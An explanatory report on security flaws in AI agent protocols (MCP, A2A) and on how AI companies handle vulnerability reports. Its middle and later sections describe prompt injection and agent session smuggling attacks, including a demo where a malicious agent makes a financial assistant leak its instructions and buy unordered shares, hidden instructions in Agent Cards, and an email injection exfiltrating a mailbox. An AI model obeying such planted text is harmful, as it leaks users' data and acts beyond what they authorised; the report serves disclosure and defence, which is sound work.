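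Google's server checked some of its input, but its web client followed redirects without checking where they led, so an approved address could redirect a request to an internal one. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the CVE record for the flaw, is dated 31 July, lists a severity of 8.0 and credits Mohiuddin. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, only one of which was restricted to approved sites. The other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's developers seem to have introduced the mistake.

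Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. The five cases partly support him by showing that capable teams make this mistake independently, but he was looking for it, so they don't show how common it is. Google's record confirms one case, while Stanciuc's account of the JPMorgan and Weaviate repairs relies on Mohiuddin. He also says that five US federal servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

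The security company Akamai found a similar pattern in MCP servers for three databases, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. The servers had well-known types of flaws, such as unchecked database queries and missing logins. The flaw in the Pinot server scored 10.0 for severity.

No single patch can fix a mistake that many teams have made separately, so someone has to find and report each instance. Common guidance can at least help developers avoid the mistake. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) proposes some in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that sets internet standards. It says servers should check a site's IP address at the moment of connection, because an attacker can point the site's name to a harmless address during an earlier check and to an internal one afterwards. Servers should repeat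 the check after every redirect. Operators should also block unnecessary outgoing connections, which would limit the damage if a developer forgot the check.

### How the login rules changed

MCP had no login rules when it launched. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists the later changes.

| Revision of the specification | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules; each developer decides |
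| 26 March 2025 | Login framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must request tokens for a named server, so a malicious server can't obtain one meant for another |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients should identify themselves with a published metadata document |
| 28 July 2026 | Automatic client registration deprecated; clients must check which login service sent a response |

Automatic registration let any MCP client sign up with any server without a person approving it, which suited a protocol with many different clients. It also let an attacker register their own program and have login codes sent to their own website. If a victim followed the attacker's link and approved the login, the attacker received the code and might then get into the victim's account. Zhou and colleagues found registration flaws on 96.6% of the 119 servers they studied, but they had chosen servers that offered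 automatic registration, so the rate among all OAuth servers is probably lower. A metadata document improves on automatic registration because the client's identity is a web address that the login service can look up.

Sources disagree about whether a login is now required. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) says the July revision mandates OAuth 2.1. Censys and Padilla, writing about earlier versions or before the revision took effect, call it optional. The most likely explanation is that the specification defines how a login must work but doesn't require a server to have one.

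A new revision doesn't change servers that are already running. Their owners have to update the code, and any outside login service has to support the new method too. The July revision requires more work than most because it also stops servers from keeping track of a session. Akamai warns, SC Media reports, that some session information now sits with the client, where an attacker could alter it, so developers must add their own checks. Owners have little reason to hurry, because an old server usually keeps working and the November 2025 rules kept automatic registration as a fallback for older software.

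Nobody has a good count of outdated servers. In April 2026, 89.4% of the services Censys found reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, which was by then two revisions behind. But an MCP server normally answers with the version the client requests, if it supports it. Censys described March 2025 as the current version, so its probe may have requested that version.

Padilla thinks the deeper cause is that MCP began with local servers, which the operating system isolates from strangers, and that its tools for building web servers still don't turn on a login by default. Padilla proposes making owners switch the login off deliberately, much as Ray has begun to do. But even careful owners depend on the SDK. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could redirect the login exchange of a client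 built with the official Python SDK. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed the flaw in September.

### When a scan needs permission

Reading public code requires no permission from the people who run it. Any MCP client asks a server for its list of tools when it connects, and Censys did only that with public servers. Calling a tool is different because it makes somebody else's machine do something, and a scanner can't tell from the tool's description whether it will search a test database, send a real email or delete a record.

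Padilla called tools on the servers and does not describe getting the owners' consent first. Padilla took considerable precautions, running no tests meant to overload a server, opening at most three simultaneous connections to shared hosting services, and retaining no data. Padilla argues that the servers were public and had no login. But one test made a live database return extra rows, and another made a server contact the service that holds its cloud credentials. The claim that every tested server was open is also hard to reconcile with the third run, in which only 106 of 464 servers required no credential.

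A missing login doesn't mean the owner has consented to access. The owner of the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found had left it open by mistake, and laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act may still apply. A cautious researcher would get the operator's permission before sending crafted input to a live tool, and always before trying to bypass a login. A bug bounty or published disclosure policy can give that permission for the systems it names.

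If the researcher doesn't have permission, they can attack a private copy, as Sun and colleagues did. This puts nobody else's data at risk, but studying source code would not have revealed the open customer database.

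## Reporting flaws in the Agent2Agent specification

The owner of a vulnerable MCP server can fix it by changing its code. A flaw in a protocol's specification is harder to fix because the finder has to convince the specification's maintainers. In September 2026, four researchers published 11 such flaws in A2A. Google had transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. In August 2026, it had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

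### From Agent Card to finished task

To book a room through another company's hotel agent, for example, an AI travel agent first fetches the hotel agent's Agent Card, usually from a standard address on the hotel company's website. It then obtains the credential the card specifies, such as an OAuth token, by some means outside A2A, and attaches it to every request.

The travel agent's first message might ask for three nights in Lisbon. The hotel agent can answer directly or open a task, which gets its own identifier. The hotel agent usually also returns a context identifier, which Microsoft (2026) compares to the identifier of a conversation thread. The travel agent includes the context identifier in later messages so that the hotel agent can link a request for "a quieter room" to the booking.

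While the task runs, the travel agent can check its status or receive updates through an open stream or at a web address it supplies. The hotel agent can pause to request more information or authorization, such as permission to charge a card. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the hotel agent returns any output, such as a booking confirmation, as an artifact.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* hides the hotel agent's inner workings by design, so it protects some parts of the exchange and relies on trust for others.

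| Stage | Protection | What the travel agent can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the card | Signature optional; checking it recommended | Whether the advertised skills are real |
| Logging in | Encryption (in production) and a check of every request, both required | Whether the hotel agent will pass the work on |
| Running the task | Access checks on tasks required, under rules each agent sets | Which models, tools and other agents do the work |
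| Pausing for authorization | Direct delivery of the credential to the agent that needs it, recommended | Which agent down the chain asked for it |
| Receiving the result | Encrypted connection | How the hotel agent produced it |

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) points out that the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind that key.

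### How A2ABreak searched the specification

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas analysed version 1.0 of the specification in *A2ABREAK* (2026). They used Claude models to turn the specification's prose into 929 short formal statements and checked each one against the original text. Of these, 283 described a state that an A2A exchange can be in or a transition from one state to another. The researchers combined them into a finite-state machine, a map of these states and transitions. Removing duplicates cut the map from 245 transitions to 76, which connect 37 states. A complete run cost about $41.

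The models then searched the map for weaknesses, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. A weakness counted only if it passed the researchers' "full compliance" test, in which everyone, including the attacker, obeys every rule marked MUST, follows every recommendation marked SHOULD and turns on every optional protection. This rules out the complaint that A2A lets companies leave their Agent Cards unsigned, because everyone in the scenario signs them. The remaining attacks would work against developers who followed the whole specification but added no protections beyond it.

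Five searches produced 17 candidates. An automated check discarded one, and three of the four researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They found one duplicate, rejected four because an existing rule prevented the attack, and confirmed 11.

| Stage | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Agents can advertise skills they lack; clients have no firm rule for which signing keys to trust |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another's conversation |
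| Running a task | Updates can continue after a client loses access; output sent in pieces lacks an integrity check; simultaneous requests can undermine an access check; nobody verifies the address for notifications |
| Pausing | An authorization can grow beyond its purpose; the original requester's identity disappears; agents can wait for one another forever; a paused task has no time limit |

Lotfi and colleagues confirmed 11 of 15 distinct candidate flaws, a precision of 73.3%. They reviewed the candidates themselves, so this figure doesn't show that A2A's maintainers would agree. They also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. That score is only possible if recall is 100% (2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846), so it doesn't account for flaws that the searches never proposed.

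The A2A specification may well have further flaws. On 14 other protocols with known maps, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model matched differently worded labels. If the A2A map has similar gaps, the method could have missed flaws there.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a map and asked it to find attacks. Two runs produced nine attacks, which all failed the same checks, mostly because the model had missed a rule that forbade them. This suggests that the map helps, although the researchers ran their own search five times and the comparison twice. A newer model might also do better without it.

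### A conversation without an owner

The flaw in how A2A handles conversations can expose one customer's history to another. For example, client A's ongoing conversation with a hotel agent contains travel dates, a budget and earlier approvals. Client B, who also has a valid login to that agent, learns A's context identifier and sends a new message that includes it but names no task. The agent is supposed to reject a message whose task and context don't match, but this message has no task to compare, so the agent opens a new task inside A's conversation and answers B using A's history. B's message also joins that history and can distort later answers to A.

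Lotfi and colleagues assume that B already knows the identifier. The specification's examples use long random strings, which are hard to guess, but a stranger might find one in a leaked log. The researchers checked the attack with Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples. It found a route to the attack with A2A's existing protections in place, but found none once each context had an owner. This shows that the attack follows from their reading of the rules, but they did not try it on a running agent.

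Lotfi and colleagues write that the access rules in section 13.1 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* cover only tasks, but that reading is open to question. By June 2026, the section required access limits for "all operations that access or list tasks and other resources", and a conversation history is arguably such a resource. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, also describes the section as requiring checks on every operation. Under this interpretation, an agent that reveals A's history to B is already breaking a rule, so the finding fails the full compliance test.

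However, the same section lets each agent define who may access what, so an agent that admits every logged-in client to every conversation could also claim to comply. The rule seems unclear rather than missing, which is still a good reason to rewrite it. Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each context to its creator and rejecting anyone else unless the creator has agreed to share it.

This flaw had been public for about six months, although they describe all 11 as new. On 25 March 2026, a developer using the name amit-raut opened a public request on GitHub to add an ownership check to the official Python SDK, and rated the flaw's severity 8.6. A maintainer replied that "the authorization model for a context is entirely up to the agent developer".

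Another maintainer explained the reasoning in April. The SDK stores tasks, so version 1.0 records who owns each one. It doesn't store or look up anything by context, but passes the context identifier and the caller's login details to the developer's own code, which can check whether the caller belongs in the conversation. The maintainer had nevertheless corrected "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code. The proposed change was still open in May.

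### An authorization request from an unknown agent

Lotfi and colleagues also examined a flaw that appears when agents delegate to further agents. Suppose the hotel agent is malicious and passes the payment to a third company's payment agent. The payment agent needs a credential, so it pauses its task and asks for one. The hotel agent pauses its own task and passes the request to the travel agent, which passes it to the user.

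A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. The user sees a credential request that appears to come from the travel agent. Neither the user nor the service that issues the credential can tell which agent requested it or how many agents lie in between. If the credential is passed back along the chain, the hotel agent can keep a copy and use it for something else.

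The specification already recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, and it warns that a credential passed along a chain is exposed to every agent on the way. Where companies do pass credentials along, it recommends making each one usable only by the agent that originally asked for it. But the request has no standard field that identifies that agent, so a user or credential service can't reliably follow this advice. This is the A2ABreak paper's strongest argument, because the specification omits information that its own advice requires.

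Lotfi and colleagues propose that the authorization request include a signed record of the original requester and each delegation. Credentials would then work only for the intended agent. In a formal model, the attack again succeeded under the current rules, but no attack appeared when the signed record was included.

The data company Eon, which uses A2A, ran into the same gap without being attacked. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at Eon that sends business questions to specialist agents. Teams can define a term such as "active customer" differently, so the specialist has to know who is asking. A2A has no standard place for the user's identity, so Eon put it inside the context identifier.

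Schifter warns that this works because Eon runs both ends. An identifier built from a user's name may also be easier to guess than a random one, although Eon's specialist limits the damage by reading data with the user's own token. Developers who copy the idea without that protection would rely on the field that Lotfi and colleagues found unprotected.

### What happened after the report

Lotfi and colleagues considered these two flaws the most severe and reported them to A2A's maintainers, with suggested remedies. The project's Technical Steering Committee replied, and the researchers say they are working with it on changes to the specification. They give no date for the report and mention no embargo, deadline or CVE identifier. They also don't mention reporting the other nine flaws, although their paper lists all 11 and their public repository contains the analysis.

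Publishing the context flaw before the specification changed was reasonable because the flaw was already public, and developers who read about it could immediately add an ownership check to their own agents. The case for publishing the delegation flaw is weaker because no developer can fully fix it alone. Companies can still reduce the risk by refusing to pass credentials through other agents, which they are more likely to do if they know about the problem.

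No revision adopting either remedy seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The rules on authorization may have become stricter over the summer. Ghumare, who read the specification in August, reports that a pause for authorization doesn't itself permit anything, and that agents must not assume a credential given during one pause covers later messages. Neither rule is in the June text's section on authorization during a task. These rules may help prevent an authorization from extending beyond its purpose, but they don't help the user identify who is asking.

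Ecosyste.ms' *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* lists a security policy file in the A2A project's main repository. The March case suggests that private reports don't always reach the right people. amit-raut said that the proposed change followed a coordinated disclosure submission, but the first maintainer to review it asked what the threat model was and why the flaws had invented identifiers. That maintainer had probably not seen the private report.

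A new rule will take time to reach users even after the maintainers agree on it. A2A has six official SDKs, so it needs coordination across them like that which MCP's policy requires for MCP's SDKs. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final, and Eon was still using version 0.3 in August.

A2A's version numbers also might not show whether an agent has adopted a fix. Agents negotiate versions using only the first two parts of the number, such as 1.0, and the specification advises against putting the third part in Agent Cards or messages. If the maintainers released a correction as 1.0.1, a client couldn't determine from the card whether an agent followed the old rule or the new one.

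### Attacks through ordinary messages

A malicious agent can also do harm without exploiting a gap in the rules. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, calls one such technique agent session smuggling. After a client agent sends a normal request, the malicious agent sends extra questions or instructions before returning the expected answer. Each message is valid A2A, and the user normally sees only the final answer.

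Unit 42 demonstrated an attack on a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one test, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions until the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research assistant supplied the news but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had never ordered. That test assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

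Unit 42 demonstrated the attack but had not seen it used in practice. It says the research reveals no vulnerability in A2A, because any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation would allow the same attack. Reporting the attack to A2A's maintainers would therefore achieve little. The financial assistant's developer can do much more, above all by making the user confirm each purchase on a screen that the model can't alter. Unit 42 also recommends ending a session when the other agent strays from the original request, although a patient attacker might avoid this by staying close to the topic.

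Attackers could exploit Agent Cards even earlier, before two agents exchange any messages. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* describes "context poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a card's text, and "shadowing", in which a fake agent imitates a trusted one. The danger comes from how developers use the cards. Eon, for instance, includes a card's descriptions and examples in the text its main model uses to choose an agent, so a hostile card could influence that choice.

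A signature protects a client against a fake card if the client already knows the real company's key, but not against a malicious company that signs a card containing hidden instructions. Clients therefore have to treat the text of a card as untrusted, whoever signed it.

A card also tells the client where to send requests, and a malicious card can list an address inside the client's own network. amit-raut's proposal would have made the Python SDK reject such addresses. The maintainers declined to block them by default because companies legitimately run agents on internal networks, but they moved address checking into a separate proposal. Eon had already added its own check.

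### A dangerous official example

Some A2A software has ordinary bugs that the usual disclosure process can handle. PraisonAI, a Python framework for building agents, published an example A2A server with a calculator tool that ran any expression it received as Python code. The server accepted connections from other machines and required no login, so a stranger could send an ordinary A2A message that made the model pass code to the calculator. The finder confirmed this with one of Google's Gemini models in May 2026.

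OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026), published on 29 June, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and lists version 4.6.40 as the fix. Like the Langflow advisory of March 2026, it includes working attack code, but this time users had a fixed version to install. It also says that other A2A servers are not automatically vulnerable. PraisonAI's example mistakenly combined an open server with a dangerous tool, and the A2A specification didn't require either.

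A scanner that reads OSV's data can warn anyone with an older version of PraisonAI, including people who have never used A2A. But it may falsely reassure developers who copied the example, because updating the package won't remove the dangerous calculator from their own programs.

| Problem | Who can fix it | How users would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Context without an owner | Each agent's developer, or the specification's maintainers for everyone | Research papers, SDK discussions or a new specification |
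| Identity lost in delegation | The specification's maintainers, then the SDKs and every agent in the chain | A new specification and SDK release notes |
| Session smuggling | The client agent's developer | Security research or the developer's own notice |
| Poisoned Agent Card | The client agent's developer; a catalogue can also remove the card | A notice from the developer or catalogue, if either sends one |
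| PraisonAI's example | PraisonAI and anyone who copied the example | The advisory and package scanners |

### Should each agent's developer close the gaps?

A2A's maintainers have a reasonable case for leaving contexts to developers. A family planning a holiday may want to share one conversation, while a bank would want to keep each customer's conversation separate. The agent's developer knows which users belong together and has the login details needed to enforce that.

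Lotfi and colleagues anticipate this objection in their method. They count a gap as intentional only if the specification deliberately leaves the protection out, not if it vaguely hands the job to developers. But section 13.1 says fairly plainly that each agent defines its own access rules, and the maintainers' replies in the spring were consistent with that. As with Ray's missing login, the disagreement is over who should protect users.

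The specification should still state the rule more clearly. The maintainers had to correct the project's own samples, so even people close to A2A had gotten it wrong. The specification already requires access checks for tasks but leaves open who may see them, and it could do the same for contexts. A family could still share a conversation under the remedy Lotfi and colleagues propose, because the conversation's owner could invite the others.

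The same objection fails when identity is lost in delegation. If the travel agent's developer adds a record of the original user, the record helps only if the hotel agent passes it on unchanged and the payment agent can interpret it. Companies that know one another can agree on an A2A extension to do this. But Schifter notes that there is nowhere to look up what an extension means, and a private agreement doesn't help with an agent that neither company has dealt with before. A2A is partly meant to let such unfamiliar agents work together, so the record has to be defined in the specification or in an extension that all the SDKs support.

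## What AI companies accept as a reportable flaw

The developer of a misled agent, such as the financial assistant in Unit 42's test, may not accept a report of the attack, because many disclosure policies exclude such attacks or never mention them.

### The policies of 264 companies

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared how AI companies treat reports of AI flaws. They collected companies from nine AI product categories defined by the market research firm Gartner, and had 264 after removing duplicates. To find each company's policy on reporting flaws, they checked bug bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found 168 policies, some little more than an email address, and no reporting channel at the other 96 companies.

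Policies at 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic, such as an excluded type of flaw or the reason for excluding it. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so the labels were fairly reliable. One researcher then labelled the rest.

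| Approach | Companies | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage AI reports and explain what qualifies; 29 list AI products or flaws in an ordinary policy; 8 send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | Companies with a policy or contact address that doesn't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no reporting channel; 7 refuse AI reports |

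The "restrictive" label is misleading, because only seven of those 103 companies had decided to turn AI reports away. The rest had no visible channel for any kind of flaw. Silence doesn't mean refusal either. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, but its developers had patched one that involved prompt injection. (The counts also don't quite fit together, since 46 proactive companies and seven refusals make 53 that mention AI, not 48.)

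The nine most welcoming companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. They usually described the flaws they wanted and gave examples, and five published testing guides. The 29 companies that only listed AI products or flaws, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, seldom explained their choices. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

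Many policies treat prompt injection differently from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the user, who persuades a model to break its own rules.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
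| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accepted flaws defined by a broken security rule, such as one customer reading another's data. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a finder should describe the damage before the technique.

Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact. Seven did so because the model was behaving as expected, which is similar to how the MCP project's list of intended behaviours works. Five cited problems with reproducing the flaw, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch it, though the claim that AI flaws can't be fixed gets much of the attention in this debate. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

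### One prompt injection report at four companies

For example, a finder sends herself an email with hidden instructions. When she asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's messages, it also sends a summary of her whole mailbox to a second account, which stands in for the attacker's. This works in four out of ten attempts. In this example, assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have the same weakness.

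| Company | The mailbox attack | An ordinary jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rejected unless it works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Excluded from the public bounty, but accepted by email |
| Google | Probably accepted | Excluded from the bounty, but Google still wants reports |
| Microsoft | Probably accepted as "Important" | No bounty, but accepted as a content report |

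The Edinburgh researchers had listed OpenAI among the companies with only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI flaws. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information, but the attack must work at least 50% of the time. A finder whose malicious email works less often could reword it until it reaches that rate, and the same weakness would then qualify. *Policy Pulse* called this the first separate bounty for AI safety issues at a major AI company, although Longpre and colleagues list an invitation-only programme that Anthropic was running in 2024.

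Anthropic's public bounty, under rules dated 7 May 2026, covers its infrastructure and code but excludes problems with "model content and responses". The rules don't name prompt injection, which involves both code and model responses. If an injected prompt makes an assistant send an email, the finder would do best to report that the assistant didn't ask for approval, since a missing approval step is a fault in the program around the model. Anthropic accepts reports of ways around the approval step in Claude Code, but warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

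Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. This helps explain why two reports on its bounty program contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two among Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other emails a summary of someone's messages to the attacker, which is almost exactly the finder's attack.

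Microsoft rates prompt injection by its consequences. An attack that steals another user's data is "Critical" if the victim does nothing and "Important" if the victim has to take some action, which probably includes asking for a summary. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, an Important prompt injection earns $1,250 to $4,000, depending on the quality of the report. The company pays the highest award that applies, so the finder could get up to $6,000 if Microsoft also classed the flaw as information disclosure. An attack that affects only the person who carries it out earns nothing.

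Microsoft also wants flaws in OpenAI's models reported directly to OpenAI. A finder outside both companies may not be able to tell whether the flaw is in the model or in Microsoft's software. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward such reports or name the model and direct finders to its developer.

### Three rewards and no advisory

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that researcher Aonan Guan found similar prompt injection flaws in three AI tools that work on GitHub. The tools read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed code change, and Guan used such text to make them reveal access keys.

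Anthropic received its report in October 2025, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 the next month. It also updated its documentation. Its current rules set a $100 reward for reports that lead to a documentation change, which may explain the small payment for a critical flaw. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary with its own disclosure policy, first called the flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

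None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. A bounty policy, which can determine whether a finder gets paid, doesn't ensure that users are warned. Guan is concerned that people using older versions may never learn that they are exposed.

### The case for a narrow scope

A model can respond differently to the same input. If a company's staff can't reproduce an attack, they can't easily judge whether it is real or whether a change has stopped it. OpenAI's 50% rule gives its staff a clear test of whether an attack is reproducible enough.

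Some flaws, such as a model's readiness to follow planted instructions, have no single fix. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security hole, which needs a fix, from a useful feature that people can misuse, which needs safeguards.

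Reviewing reports also takes time, and a jailbreak can be reworded endlessly. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

The researchers' main reply is that companies should judge a flaw by the damage it can do. Piao and colleagues argue that a company should pay to fix a leak of sensitive user data whether the attacker used a database query or a prompt. By that standard OpenAI's threshold is too strict, because an attacker can keep trying. If each email has a 40% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Under a better rule, companies would ask finders how many times they tried and how often they succeeded, then weigh that rate against the possible harm.

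The lack of a complete fix is also a weak reason to reject the mailbox report. The developer could require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, even if the model remained easy to mislead.

Anthropic already pays for reports of some flaws that it can reduce but probably not eliminate. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across many prompts) that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has resolved. Others can submit universal jailbreaks through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing the safeguards of other companies' models.

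The companies have a stronger case on ordinary jailbreaks. A user who coaxes a rude reply from a chatbot harms nobody else, and paying for each new wording would use up money and staff time. Piao and colleagues ask companies only to track content problems, not to bring them into scope. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents the researchers linked to companies in their sample, yet only 5% of the companies accepted such reports. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so the 41% probably overstates these problems' share of all AI failures. The figure is still a good reason for companies to keep a working channel for reports they won't pay for.

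### A common form for AI flaws

Reporting the mailbox flaw to all four companies means finding and completing four forms. Until it closed an earlier disclosure programme in May, Anthropic (2026) asked finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form published in June 2026, to replace these separate reports with a single submission.

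Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS. These counts describe stated procedures, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether a flaw was already public, which recipients said they needed to know to set priorities.

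Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, while the companies receiving reports wanted details such as the model's version and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six fields, offers up to 30, and shows many of the optional ones only when relevant.

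The form has eight steps. In the first, the finder answers three yes-or-no questions. She answers that her mailbox flaw hasn't caused harm yet, that a malicious person could use it, and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last question, the form would stop the report and direct her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Based on her answers, the form classifies the report as a vulnerability, not an incident or a hazard.

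She then identifies the affected assistants and can add her contact details. Later questions cover the possible harm, how to reproduce the attack and whether she plans to publish. She can include her success rate, and the form shows the usage policies of the products she has selected. In the last step she downloads the report as a file that other software can read, or chooses recipients from a list that FLARE-AI suggests. For this flaw she might pick the four developers and CERT/CC. FLARE-AI sends the report through each recipient's official email address or software interface and by default keeps no copy. (Public trackers of AI flaws can receive reports too.)

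A shared report could reveal each developer's unpatched flaws to its competitors. FLARE-AI's design limits incident databases to public information but gives developers the full technical details. Under Anthropic's current rules, finders may not give a third party any details of a flaw in its systems without written confirmation, although they may report similar flaws elsewhere. A finder who sends everyone one combined report could therefore lose Anthropic's promise not to take legal action. It would be safer to generate a separate report for each developer or ask CERT/CC to coordinate.

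FLARE-AI also leaves each company's scope unchanged. OpenAI could receive a complete, well-organised report and still reject it because the attack worked only 40% of the time. The form solves the delivery problem, which matters most to finders who don't know where to send a report.

There is little evidence so far that people are using FLARE-AI to report new flaws. During the consultation, security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as the lack of an "unknown" option. Several organisations that helped design the form have promised to connect their systems to it. But Longpre and colleagues give no figures for reports sent or flaws fixed, and they leave the effect on reporting rates and review times to future research. Since FLARE-AI doesn't normally store reports, reliable figures would probably have to come from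 the organisations that receive them.

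## Giving AI and agent flaws an identifier and a severity score

Aonan Guan's three prompt injection reports earned bounties but no CVE identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) determine whether a flaw can have an identifier, regardless of a company's bounty scope. The current version took effect on 25 August.

Under these rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA can't refuse an identifier solely because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, describes an older rule that generally limited identifiers to software that customers could install or control. That rule would have excluded an assistant that runs only on its maker's servers.

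The CNA with the closest scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root directs another CNA to assign the identifier. Guan's flaws are public, so this route should be available for them.

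### Four flaws under the same rules

The missing login check in Quayside, the invented model server, is an easy case for assigning an identifier because people install the product and the flaw lets a stranger run commands on it. A CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of announcing an identifier, and should publish it within 72 hours of learning that someone else has made the identifier public. By that standard, MITRE published OX's LiteLLM record about three months late, assuming it knew of OX's advisory.

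Insecure defaults are harder to classify, and the August revision expanded the guidance on them. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but they may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. Ray's open API was documented but not widely known, so VulnCheck would probably have a better case for its rejected identifier today. However, the new rules don't apply to past assignments.

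EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot could follow when answering a later question, leaking internal data. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, that customers had nothing to install, and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

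Microsoft still gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, with a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services (GCVE, 2025). The record has a one-sentence description and a dash in place of a version number, so customers can't use it to confirm the fix. But they can cite the identifier when they ask Microsoft whether anyone took their data before May.

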